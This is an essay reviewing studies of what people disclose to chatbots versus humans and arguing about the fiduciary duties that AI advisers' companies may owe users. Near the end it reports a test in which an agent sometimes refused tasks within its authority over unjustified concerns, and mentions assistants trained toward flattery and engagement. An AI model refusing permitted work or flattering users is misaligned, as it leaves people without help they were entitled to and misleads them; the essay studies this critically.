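Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, set out to show that chatbots make patients more open and found the opposite. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation in which the patient feels cut off from friends and family. It ends with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Patients who truthfully answered yes would be disclosing a possible symptom of psychosis. One group imagined the conversation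 face to face. The other two saw it as a smartphone chat, either with "Dr. Johnny Doe" or with "MindGuideBot", which was labelled on screen as an AI. The wording of the conversation was the same for all three groups.

Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor face to face, 4.23 with the doctor on a screen and 3.85 with the chatbot. According to the abstract, people were significantly less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the chatbot differed significantly only from the face-to-face doctor (d = 0.59), not from the doctor on the screen (d = 0.22). More than half of the gap between the face-to-face doctor and the chatbot was already present with the doctor on the screen.

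The doctor and the chatbot were not necessarily equivalent either, because many people did not notice that the doctor was human. Alsaad and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they had chatted with a machine. The average was 5.92 in the chatbot group, 5.12 in the group with the doctor on the screen, and 3.10 among those who imagined a doctor in the room. If much of the on-screen doctor group thought they were talking to a bot, the experiment largely compared two supposed bots and would have understated any real preference for humans. But some may have agreed with the statement only because they were looking at a phone.

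Their explanation is that distrust of medical AI outweighs the relief of not being judged. That is plausible, and it fits *Digital Confessions*, where trust in the chatbot was lower, but they did not measure trust. They did measure how uninhibited people felt, and found no significant difference between the three groups.

A larger experiment tested whether chatbots are especially appealing for embarrassing topics. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, surveyed 1,388 people from a representative Dutch panel. Each read two scenarios in which they had a medical condition and turned to an AI chatbot. One condition was less sensitive, such as anaemia, and the other more sensitive, such as an eating disorder. Sensitivity did not significantly affect people's willingness to share personal information, which averaged 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were very slightly less inclined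 to use the chatbot at all for the more sensitive conditions (2.75 against 2.83).

This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people tell machines what they would keep from other people, because the experiment had no human listener for comparison. If people would tell a human less about an eating disorder than about anaemia, but would tell a chatbot the same amount about both, the chatbot would have a larger advantage over the human on the more sensitive subject. The example scenarios also began with a visit to a doctor or psychologist, so the imagined patient had already told a professional and had less reason to prefer a machine.

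A more general reason to discount imagined disclosures is that people asked what they would tell a chatbot may consult their opinion of AI, whereas in a real conversation they have a particular question and often a problem they want solved. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated artificial partners much lower than humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy (−0.71) in studies that asked them only to imagine the partner, but the difference disappeared (0.08) in studies where they interacted with the partner. They did not test whether disclosure follows the same pattern, because the disclosure results varied no more than chance could explain. The difference between imagined and real conversations cannot be the whole explanation, since the people in Glasgow had real conversations and still said more to the human.

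People who have just been interviewed by an AI do sound less reluctant. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI system phoned people and asked them survey questions on subjects including personal finances, crime and violence. Most of those who answered a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable discussing these subjects with the AI as with a human, but only six people in the second round preferred the AI, and nobody in the first round did. The follow-up probably missed people who disliked the idea enough to hang up, and people who feel comfortable with an AI don't necessarily tell it more.

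### Who chooses to confide in a chatbot

Experiments assign people a partner, but outside the laboratory people choose whether to confide in a chatbot or a human. An average difference of zero in experiments therefore does not mean that people who confide in chatbots would tell a human just as much. Suppose one person in ten discloses a standard deviation more to a chatbot than to a human, and the other nine each disclose about a ninth of a standard deviation less. An experiment that randomly assigns all of them will find no average difference. But if only the first group confides in chatbots outside the laboratory, the people who do so will tell them far more than they would tell a person.

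In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of the 15 people interviewed by an AI model said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing or evaluating them. They were a minority, as were the 39% of respondents in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey who had confided in an AI. Beets and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots, especially those who often used them for health questions, were more willing to disclose to one than people who had not.

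The experiments also tend to leave out the people most likely to gain from a machine that does not judge. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people who had mental health difficulties, were in psychiatric or psychotherapeutic treatment, or misused alcohol or drugs. Zhou and colleagues included only studies of healthy adults, which would have ruled out studies of patients, yet Weisband and Kiesler had found that computer forms made the largest difference among medical and psychiatric patients.

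However, choice alone could produce the same evidence even if people are no more candid with chatbots. People may become more open with chatbots by using them, in which case the cause is familiarity rather than a prior preference. Others may be open with everyone. Beets and colleagues cite research by McBain and colleagues in which people were more likely to use a chatbot for their mental health if they had also talked to a physician about it, so those users were not avoiding doctors. In the Dutch survey, people who liked to ask their own specialist many questions were less willing to disclose to a chatbot, while those who liked to consult other doctors and institutions were slightly more willing.

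An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking people whether they would rather tell a human or a chatbot, then assigning them to one or the other regardless of their answer. If self-selection explains the confessions people report, people should disclose more to whichever they preferred. If those who preferred the chatbot disclose just as much to a human, they preferred it for some other reason, such as speed or cost.

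## Why people hold back less with a machine

On average, people tell a chatbot no more than they tell a human, but some tell it things they have told nobody else. People have also long disclosed things on computer forms that they kept from interviewers. Researchers offer several explanations. With a machine, nobody else is in the room and nobody seems to be watching. People may not expect a machine to judge them, and it has no friends in common with them who might hear what they said. They may also assume that computers are secure, or feel that whatever they type disappears. Most of these explanations depend on people's beliefs, some of which are false.

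### Nobody present and nobody watching

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways an interviewer can inhibit people, mere presence and mere belief. Mere presence is another person being in the room, and mere belief is the belief that a human is observing one's answers, whether or not anyone is. The two usually occur together, but one survey technique separates them. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, with the interviewer still present but unable to see the answer.

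Gratch and colleagues did the reverse, removing the person from the room and varying only what participants believed. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. The character nodded, smiled and offered sympathy, and its questions moved from small talk to symptoms such as poor sleep.

The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer program controlled the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the character said. Independently of what they told participants, the researchers had software run the character in some sessions and a hidden human operator run it in others, so some people who thought that no human was listening were wrong. Afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires, including one on how much they had feared being judged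 badly and one on impression management.

| Average score | Told "computer" | Told "human" | Computer in fact | Human in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear and less impression management, although the second difference was only just significant. Whether a person or a computer actually controlled the character made no significant difference to either score.

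The effect on fear was smaller than the paper suggests. It gives an effect size (d) of 0.75, which would be nearly large, but this does not fit its own test statistic, an F of 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom. For two groups of about equal size:

d ≈ 2 × √(F / degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39

The same formula reproduces the paper's two effect sizes for how usable people found the system, so 0.75 is probably a mistake. With a d of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who believed a human was watching has a 61% chance of reporting more fear than a randomly chosen person who didn't believe this. With a d of 0.75, the chance would be 70%.

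The researchers also kept only 154 of the 239 participants, and then lost nine more sessions to software failures. In 21 of the excluded sessions, the operator had found out what the participant believed. At least 64 other participants gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. If those who suspected a hidden watcher were also the most afraid of judgment, dropping them made the computer group look calmer than it was. The fear questionnaire may have had a similar effect. It asked whether people had been afraid of the interviewer noticing their shortcomings, and someone who thinks the interviewer is a program may disagree because the question makes little sense to them.

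None of these scores measures what people disclosed. Lucas and the same colleagues studied behaviour in a companion paper from the same year, apparently with the same recruits. A University of Southern California news article, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), reports that a researcher analysed videos of the interviews. Participants who believed that only a computer was involved were more open, even when the character asked what they felt guilty about, and their faces showed more intense sadness. Facial expressions are useful evidence because they do not depend on how people read a questionnaire, but people may hide sadness from an observer without withholding any facts. Everyone talked to the same virtual human, so the experiment could not support the article's further conclusion that patients disclose more to virtual humans than to real ones.

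Another study from the same institute, Faust and Artstein's *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers*, did compare the animated character with a real interviewer. Participants talked substantially less to the character, which a human controlled, and produced twice as many filled pauses, such as "um". People in the Glasgow experiments also said most to the human. A human interviewer's presence may make people more guarded but still keep them talking.

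### A face and a friendly manner

How much people disclose to a machine may depend on its appearance as well as on their belief that it is a machine. Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to answer sensitive questions from a recorded voice, a human-like animated character or a human interviewer. They measured disclosure using both the students' own ratings and trained judges' scores. Students disclosed more to the faceless voice than to the character and the human taken together, and disclosure to those two did not differ significantly. Even an artificial face may make people hold back, but with only about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the character and the human.

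A human-like manner might also help by building rapport. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues tested this on American soldiers in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017). Soldiers have a practical reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress, because their answers to the official post-deployment health assessment go into their military records, and a positive result may affect later postings and security clearances.

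In the first study, 24 National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan answered three questions, about unwanted memories, avoidance and being easily startled. Each person answered on the official form, on an anonymous computer version and in conversation with an animated interviewer like the one in the 2014 experiment. In total, they reported 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the interviewer. Since the anonymous form and the interviewer were equally anonymous, Lucas and colleagues suggest that rapport led people to report more to the interviewer.

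However, the character had asked easier questions. The forms asked whether soldiers had ever had an experience so "frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had given them nightmares or unwanted thoughts in the past month, while the character invited them to talk about any bad dreams or recurring thoughts. A second study, of 126 soldiers and veterans, used the same wording for both. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the character and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a smaller gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

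The gap was clear among people who had reported milder symptoms on a separate questionnaire (0.53 against 0.17). Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because choosing people who reported little on one form also picks out those who happened to be answering forms sparingly that day, and they would tend to report more on any other measure. In both studies, everyone completed the anonymous form before the interview, and only the interview let them answer in their own words. Neither study had a human interviewer, so they cannot show that soldiers tell a machine more than they would tell a person.

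Rapport may wear off, or even work against candour, as people get used to a machine. Gratch and colleagues cite a doctoral dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients' social desirability bias grew over time with a virtual human but declined with a text-based system. Most AI advisers are closer to the text-based system, although many now also have a voice.

A chatbot's warmth can also get people to share more without changing what they believe about it. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One participant thought the main problem was impulsivity, because it is easy to reveal something about your medical history when you are "caught up in the conversation".

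### No judgment and no gossip

Users often say they confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them and will not tell anyone. A chatbot seems to offer both advantages, while a human listener may offer only one. A therapist may keep a secret and still think less of the patient, and a stranger on a train may be shocked but has no one to tell who knows the speaker.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support, then interviewed them. Seventeen mentioned being safe from judgment or from having their problems passed on. All 24 mentioned convenience. Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health coaching software, wrote about matters they would not normally be comfortable sharing with other people, such as a relative's death. One felt able to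 do so "because it is not an actual person".

A larger survey suggests how far freedom from judgment can explain this confiding. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,400 people in Japan to a 2025 survey on generative AI. Respondents could say that they used AI because it is not human and they need not worry about what it thinks. The survey also recorded whether they felt that the AI reasoned as they did. Among people who reported neither perception, 8.9% had consulted AI about something they could not tell others. The share was 40.7% among those who reported only the first and 52.5% among those who reported both.

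People who value a listener that is not human are much more likely to confide in an AI, though confiding in one may also teach people that they need not worry about its opinion. But only 152 of the 2,400 people chose this reason. By Shibuya's figures, 289 people had confided something they could not tell others, and 220 of them, about three quarters, had not chosen it.

Gossip is the main theme of *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026), which draws on interviews with 15 users of AI companions such as Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Several felt safer with the chatbot because it had no connection to the people in their lives. One said that with Replika there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Chiu and Foote distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns what other individuals learn, from vertical privacy, which concerns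 what companies and governments learn. Their interviewees were mostly relaxed about horizontal privacy but often uneasy about vertical privacy. One was sure that the company would keep a copy of any conversation a user deleted. Others worried more that the company would lose their conversations, because they valued their relationship with the chatbot.

People can also feel unobserved when they know someone is watching. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* felt freer to share because they did not feel observed, even though a researcher had introduced the study and stayed on the video call, sharing a screen and taking notes. They were looking at the shared screen rather than at a face. Apparently people become guarded only when a watcher is noticeable, so someone may know that a company stores their chats and still write as if it did not.

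### Machines as a safe place for secrets

Some people believe that machines handle information more safely than humans do, a rule of thumb researchers call the machine heuristic. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either human or machine, that then asked for their credit card details. People who believed strongly in the heuristic were more willing than others to give their details to the machine, but the two groups were equally willing to give them to a human. People without a strong belief in the heuristic were as willing to give their details to the machine as to the human.

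In the experiment described in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants reported their intention to hand over the card number but did not have to do it. A card number is also not embarrassing, so the result concerns fear of theft rather than fear of judgment. A person might trust a machine with their savings and still be ashamed to tell it about their drinking. Sundar warned that the people who build and run a machine could exploit this trust to extract information, even though the machine has no motive of its own.

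Weisband and Kiesler suggested that computer forms give people "an illusion of privacy, the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer". Chatbots can strengthen that impression by what they say about their memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans chat with a bot on two days, once about hobbies and tastes and once about loneliness and lost relationships. The bot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared, and to the rest as a companion that would. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than to the companion (5.2). There was no significant difference when they had chatted about hobbies the day before.

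The researchers logged everything both groups wrote so that they could fix technical problems and count words, but they did not read it. The stranger's promise was accurate in that the bot did not use the first conversation in the second. But anyone who concluded that their words about loneliness no longer existed was mistaken. A company may keep records of a conversation that its chatbot cannot recall, so a true statement about the chatbot's memory can mislead people about whether their words were kept.

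### True beliefs and false ones

In the 2014 experiment, people who wrongly believed that no human was listening reported no more fear than people who believed it correctly. If disclosure follows the same pattern, a company can gain as much candour from a false belief as from a true one. That gives it a commercial reason to make users feel unobserved, but not to actually give them privacy. It also means that users' openness is not evidence that they have any privacy.

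| What the person believes | Whether it is true |
|---|---|
| Nobody else is in the room | Usually, and the person can check |
| Nobody is watching as I type | Usually, but the person cannot check |
| It will not think less of me | Probably, though a human who reads the conversation later might |
| It will not gossip about me | Usually, because it does not know the person's friends, though they may still see the record |
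| Machines keep information safer than people do | Sometimes, depending on who runs the machine |
| Nobody can read this | Often false, because companies store conversations |

People often hold a mix of true and false beliefs about how private a chatbot is. The Replika user who saw no risk of gossip also thought it safe to share any text because it could not "really be traced back to me". That is doubtful for anyone who describes their own life in detail. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) studied mothers who had moved from Facebook groups to chatbots. One pointed out that a group's administrators can see who wrote an anonymous post and said that AI has "no such problems". She was right that a chatbot has no group administrator, but the company that runs it may be able to link a conversation to an account.

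Someone who tells an assistant about their drinking because they correctly believe it will not tell their friends is making a reasonable choice, and the company has not misled them. The remaining ethical question is what the company does with its knowledge of them, including whether it uses their ease to draw out more than the advice requires. A company can also make a true belief false later. If it adds a feature that shares an assistant's memory among members of a household, the drinker's partner may learn what the drinker wrote before the feature existed. Because it invited confidences on the old terms, the company should keep earlier conversations out of the new feature unless the user agrees.

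A user's false belief that chats are private is a problem even if no employee ever reads them. If the drinker would have held back the message knowing that an employee could read it, the false belief took that choice away. The company's share of the blame depends on where the belief came from. If it told users that nobody could read their chats, it deceived them. If it said nothing but knew that many users believed this, it took advantage of their mistake. A user who ignored a clear and prominent notice has less reason to complain.

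Telling people the facts can correct a false belief about privacy, though not a dislike of machines, but it may also lead some people to stop confiding. Someone who writes about suicidal thoughts only because they think nobody will ever read the messages may stop when they learn otherwise, and may have nobody else to tell. That harm does not justify leaving them misinformed, because the people most afraid of exposure are often those it would hurt most.

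How much people lose by learning about the company's records also depends on which belief led them to confide. Those who confide because a chatbot does not judge them can learn about the records and keep confiding. Many of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had done so, and protected themselves by using false names or withholding photographs. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people whose chatbot said it would remember them rated themselves about as honest as other participants did, and did not write significantly less.

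## How a disclosure can create a duty

Hearing a secret creates few obligations. A train passenger who overhears a stranger admit to drinking every day should not spread the story, but has no duty to advise the stranger about alcohol withdrawal. If an AI adviser or the company behind it owes more than the passenger does, something else about the conversation must explain why. Four explanations are plausible. The company may have encouraged the user to rely on the adviser (invited reliance). The user may now be easier to harm (vulnerability). The adviser may have learned something that changes what careful advice would be (knowledge). The user may have confided because of a false belief that the company could have corrected (mistaken consent).

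### How doctors and lawyers come to owe duties

A professional's duties usually begin when the professional acts, not when the client discloses something. According to *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) in the American Medical Association's ethical code, the relationship starts when a physician begins to serve a patient's medical needs. This normally follows a request, but in an emergency it can happen without the patient's consent. From then on, the physician must put the patient's welfare above self-interest and obligations to others. The physician owes the same duty to an unconscious patient who has disclosed nothing.

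A lawyer's duty to keep a confidence can begin before there is a client. Under *Rule 1.18 Duties to Prospective Client* (2005) of the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer who has consulted with someone about possibly representing them may not use or reveal what they said, with some exceptions. This holds even if the conversation was brief and the person never became a client. According to the official comment, a consultation has probably taken place if a lawyer invites people to send information about their case, without clear warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations, and someone responds. If the lawyer merely advertised their experience and contact details, a person who writes in about their case is not protected, because they had no reason to expect that the lawyer was willing to discuss it.

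*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) separates relationships that are fiduciary by legal category, such as trusteeship, from those that become fiduciary through the parties' behavior. The second kind arises when one party has undertaken, in words or through its conduct, to serve the other's interests, and the other has good reason to rely on that undertaking. Power over someone is not enough, since an employer has great power over an employee's welfare without being the employee's fiduciary. Because chatbots belong to no established category, any fiduciary duty to their users has to come from what the company and its product do.

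### Four grounds, tested on the drinker

Lange argues that a developer can give such an undertaking by designing an assistant that comes across as attentive and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger if the developer built the assistant for support or sensitive advice, if the assistant invites a lot of disclosure and personalisation, and if the developer intends it for long-term use. In Lange's view, a general assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal context, meets all three conditions.

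Suppose someone who drinks every day opens an assistant for the first time and asks how to stop. The company has done little to encourage them to rely on the assistant, so they are in much the same position as someone who writes to a lawyer unprompted. That changes when the assistant asks how much they drink and whether they have ever had a seizure. A reasonable person would take those questions to mean that the answers will be used to help them, so the company should not use the answers against them.

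Companies often add a disclaimer that their chatbot is not a professional. The Minnesota comment allows clear warnings to limit a lawyer's obligations, but Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that a company that cultivates trust should not be able to disclaim its duties through boilerplate terms of service. These positions are compatible, because a plain warning beside the text box can stop a person from relying on the assistant in a way that an unread clause cannot. Even a plain warning stops being effective if the assistant then behaves like a counsellor for six months. Marks notes that a chatbot, unlike earlier technologies, can create the duty by itself through what it tells people and the trust it builds.

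Vulnerability is a weaker ground for a duty. The drinker faces two dangers. One is that the record of the conversation could reach a partner or an employer. The company created that danger by keeping the record, and anyone who creates a hazard ordinarily has to guard against it, whether or not anybody trusted them. The other is withdrawal, which was already a danger before the conversation. It makes bad advice more harmful, but it cannot explain why the assistant must give good advice when the passenger on the train need not give any.

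The law professor Daniel Solove puts more weight on vulnerability. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, he writes that fiduciary law is, at its core, about unequal power. But he adds that the law holds the stronger party to a higher standard only sometimes, so when it does must depend on something besides the inequality.

What an assistant knows about a person affects how careful its advice must be. An assistant can reasonably suggest giving up alcohol to someone who asks how to be healthier, but it should not tell a heavy daily drinker to stop tonight. The assistant takes on a duty of care by giving advice, and the disclosure raises the standard the advice must meet. The same standard applies whether the person confided the drinking or the assistant learned of it from an uploaded medical report.

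Lange goes further and argues that a developer has a duty to look for harm. People who read their own conversations one exchange at a time may not notice a harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, but the developer could detect it in data from many users. Lange holds that a developer that could look but doesn't breaches this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

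Lange acknowledges that the developer would have to observe its users more closely. Someone who confided because nobody seemed to be watching may prefer the risk to being observed. Lange would let a company choose a design that leaves it knowing less if its aim is to protect privacy, but not if its aim is to avoid knowing. Outsiders can judge that aim only if the company documents its decisions and lets independent reviewers see the records.

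Mistaken consent arises when the drinker writes the message believing that no human can read it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) found that every provider it reviewed reserves the right to have humans read conversations, but that only Gemini warns users of this in its interface. A company that could correct the mistake with a line of text but does not has received information that the person never knowingly agreed to share with its staff.

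The resulting duty is narrow. The company should tell people the truth before they confide, and let anyone who confided under a mistaken belief have the record deleted. This duty does not give anyone a right to sound medical advice. It also does not depend on a relationship of trust, because even strangers should not profit from a mistake they know about and could easily correct.

People seem to think that consent matters when chatbot data is used. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked respondents to rate hypothetical uses of this data. Of the factors it varied, only informed consent, anonymity and the removal of personal information made a use more acceptable.

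### Information fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin turned the analogy with doctors and lawyers into a general proposal. Traditionally, a fiduciary manages money or other property for someone else. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) asked what should follow when people entrust personal information instead. A company that deals with its users at arm's length owes them only what it has promised, often in terms of service that it can change, but an information fiduciary would have a duty not to use their information against their interests, even if it had promised nothing. Solove points out that he and Ian Kerr had proposed similar ideas in the early 2000s, but it was Balkin's version that drew the attention of American legislators.

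Balkin later set out duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). A company would have to ensure that anyone it shared the data with had the same duties. It would also owe these duties to non-users whose data it collects. That would protect the drinker's partner, who has not relied on the company or agreed to anything.

The best-known objection concerns loyalty. Khan and Pozen use Facebook as their example in *Symposium*, a post introducing their essay *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Since Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, it has little financial reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen think only ending advertising based on users' behaviour could resolve the conflict in the users' favour, and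 Balkin had ruled that out. They also fear that legislators who adopt the fiduciary label will neglect stronger measures against the companies' market power.

Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that they misread corporate law. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, directors must pursue profit within the law. A director who deliberately has the company break a legal obligation may be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to respect it, just as they have to respect safety law. Tuch adds that financial services companies have shareholders and already owe fiduciary duties to clients, and that a strong temptation to act selfishly is a reason to impose such duties.

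Tuch's answer rebuts the claim that the two sets of duties are legally incompatible. But it works only for duties that the law imposes, and a voluntary promise of loyalty protects users much less when profits fall. Companies also still have a motive to read their duty as narrowly as they can, and users will rarely notice if they do. In The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who favour a duty of loyalty, respond to critics who say that violations would be hard to detect. They argue that the duty would limit what companies may do with data whatever their privacy policies say. That is an advantage, but it does not make violations easier to detect.

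Khan and Pozen made two further objections that apply less well to AI advisers than to Facebook. They argued that Facebook, unlike a doctor, does not exercise professional judgment on behalf of individual users, and that it does not need their personal data to connect them with one another. An assistant that answers the drinker does give individual advice, and it has to ask personal questions to do so safely. Their objection that users do not understand what they are agreeing to applies fully to AI advisers, and the drinker's mistake about human readers is an example.

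The same may be true of the objection about advertising. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. If a company sold advertising based on conversations about drinking, private clinics would pay well to reach drinkers, whether or not those drinkers needed a clinic. A subscription removes the advertiser, but some conflict of interest remains because the company still gains if the person keeps coming back.

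Lange argues that a company should eliminate such a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for user engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves. If it can do neither, it must give up the conflicted activity. Lange considers the conflict harder to neutralise in an assistant than in a financial adviser, because the adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while a company may train the assistant directly on measures of engagement.

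Legal scholars disagree about whether courts could apply fiduciary duties to AI advisers now. Marks thinks they could. He argues that Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because digital platforms lack a defined purpose, real delegation from users and the vulnerability that comes with trust. In his view, companies now cultivate all three when they market AI as an adviser or therapist. Courts have long asked whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary in fact, and Marks wants them to look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself and how people actually rely on it.

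In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief on AI agents, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think that courts are unlikely to do this and that a statute or regulation is necessary. They disagree with Marks partly about doctrine. They start from the law of agency, which requires whoever delegates a task to control whoever carries it out, while Marks starts from the broader category of relationships built on trust. Their proposal is also narrower, covering an AI system only when it acts for the user with delegated authority. The drinker would be protected when an assistant booked a clinic for them but not when it only answered their question. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would extend a fiduciary standard to conversational agents in general and make it a principle of design as well as law.

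Such a standard would demand more than avoiding harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she profits breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same point about a lawyer who trades shares using what a client said. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists training new models on confidential information when the user did not ask for this as an example of disloyalty by AI agents. On this view, a company that trained a model on the drinker's message without permission would wrong the drinker even if nobody traced the message to them.

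### Diaries, search engines and free adults

A sceptic may object that people have always put secrets into things that have no duty to them. They write about their drinking in a diary or type it into a search engine, and nobody thinks the diary has a duty to warn them about seizures. The comparison shows which grounds for a duty are missing in each case.

| Ground | Paper diary | Search engine | AI adviser |
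|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reliance | None | Weak if it only lists other people's pages | Strong once it asks questions and gives advice |
| Vulnerability | Someone may find the diary | A company may store the query | A company may store the conversation |
| Knowledge | Nobody receives the information | The company's system receives a few words | The company's system receives details and fits its advice to them |
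| Mistaken consent | None, since the owner knows where the diary is | Possible | Possible |

The sceptic is right that a diary creates no duty, because no one else receives the words or replies. But a company that stores diary entries on its servers should tell users truthfully who can read them, even though it gives no advice. A search engine company should be equally truthful about who can read users' searches. Balkin wrote that search functionality alone should not make a service an information fiduciary, and that duties should depend on the service and the kind of dependence it creates. A list of links invites little reliance, but a search engine that writes its own answer to a question about alcohol withdrawal is giving advice and should do so carefully.

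Adults may confide in whomever they like. They may tell a bartender about their drinking, and a company should not stop them from telling a chatbot. Sceptics cite this freedom as another argument against a duty, but it does not release the listener. Patients also choose their doctors freely, and the doctors still owe them confidentiality. A free choice can reduce what the listener owes if the person understands the terms. The Minnesota rules let a prospective client agree that the lawyer may later use what they said, but only if the agreement is express and the client gives informed consent. An adult who knows that staff may read a chat, and writes anyway, cannot complain of being misled, but can still complain if the advice was careless or the company sold the record.

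Respect for adults also limits what a company may do in their name. Lange argues that a developer acts in bad faith if, without users' authorisation, it changes an assistant they already rely on to fit the developer's own view of what is good for them, even if that view is correct. An adviser's duty to a person therefore doesn't give it a general licence to manage them, though it may sometimes have to disagree with them.

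The sceptic's best argument is that heavy duties would make assistants refuse to talk. A company that fears blame for a bad answer about alcohol may train its model to say only that the person should see a doctor. Someone who cannot afford a doctor, or is too ashamed to see one, might then stop drinking alone, without any warning about seizures. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a small test of an AI agent against fiduciary duties in 47 scenarios, suggests how this could happen. The model sometimes declined requests within its authority, citing concerns that the scenario did not justify. The scenarios involved carrying out tasks rather than giving advice, so the test shows only that a model can be too cautious with tasks of this kind.

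The worry is justified where a rule penalises harmful answers and ignores harmful refusals, because people harmed by a refusal seldom know what advice they should have received. A sensible duty of care would count both as failures. The assistant could meet it by saying that sudden withdrawal can be dangerous, asking a few questions and explaining when to get medical help. The other duties, to keep a record secure and tell the truth about who can read it, give a company much less reason to refuse. Meeting them costs money and may drive some users away, but giving worse advice doesn't make them easier to meet.

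### Who has to act

A model is a pattern of trained behaviour, with no legal personality and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, no assets to pay for a breach. Any duty to warn the drinker that a court can enforce must therefore fall on a company, even though it is natural to say that the assistant owes the warning. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) identifies a difficulty with this, since the model cannot be a responsible subject and no single human fully controls what it writes in a particular conversation.

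Responsibility does not usually require full control. A hospital does not choose each word its nurses speak, but it chooses whom to hire, how to train them and whether to act on complaints. Similarly, a developer decides what to train a model on, which answers to reward and what to test before release. It cannot guarantee that the model will always warn a heavy drinker, but it can find out how often the model fails to and decide not to offer it as a health adviser if it fails too often. Saying that the model should warn the drinker means that the developer has a duty to aim for that behaviour and check for it.

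Which company bears the duty is a harder question. Marks places responsibility on the deployer, which put the system in front of the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues place it on both developer and deployer. Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the matter it concerns, so companies that share control share the duty. Suppose a firm sells a recovery app built on another company's model, advertises it as private and stores the conversations. The firm should be responsible for the advertisement and the records. If the model tends to recommend sudden abstinence, the developer should correct that, and the firm should have tested for it before offering the app to people who drink.

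Lange's rule is the fairest of the three, but it could leave the drinker with two companies that blame each other. Users cannot see which company trained the model or which holds their records. It would be better for the deployer to answer to the user first for the whole service, then recover its costs from the developer if the developer was at fault. The problem disappears when one company is both developer and deployer. It changes when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, a case Lange leaves open. The developer then has no record to protect, but it still decided how the model was trained to answer questions about alcohol.

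A company must fulfil some of its duties during the conversation, when only the model can act in time. Its other duties involve decisions and records that the model does not control.

| Duty | What the model can do | What only a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Ask about seizures and warn about sudden withdrawal | Test how reliably the model does this, and correct failures |
| Truth about privacy | Correct a user who writes that nobody can read the chat | Give the model accurate facts and notify users of changes |
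| Confidentiality | Avoid mentioning the drinking to someone else on a shared account | Limit staff access, secure the records and delete them |
| Loyalty | Recommend what suits the drinker, including leaving the chat | Keep advertisers and engagement targets from shaping the advice |
| Honest disagreement | Tell the drinker that their plan is dangerous | Stop rewarding flattery in training |

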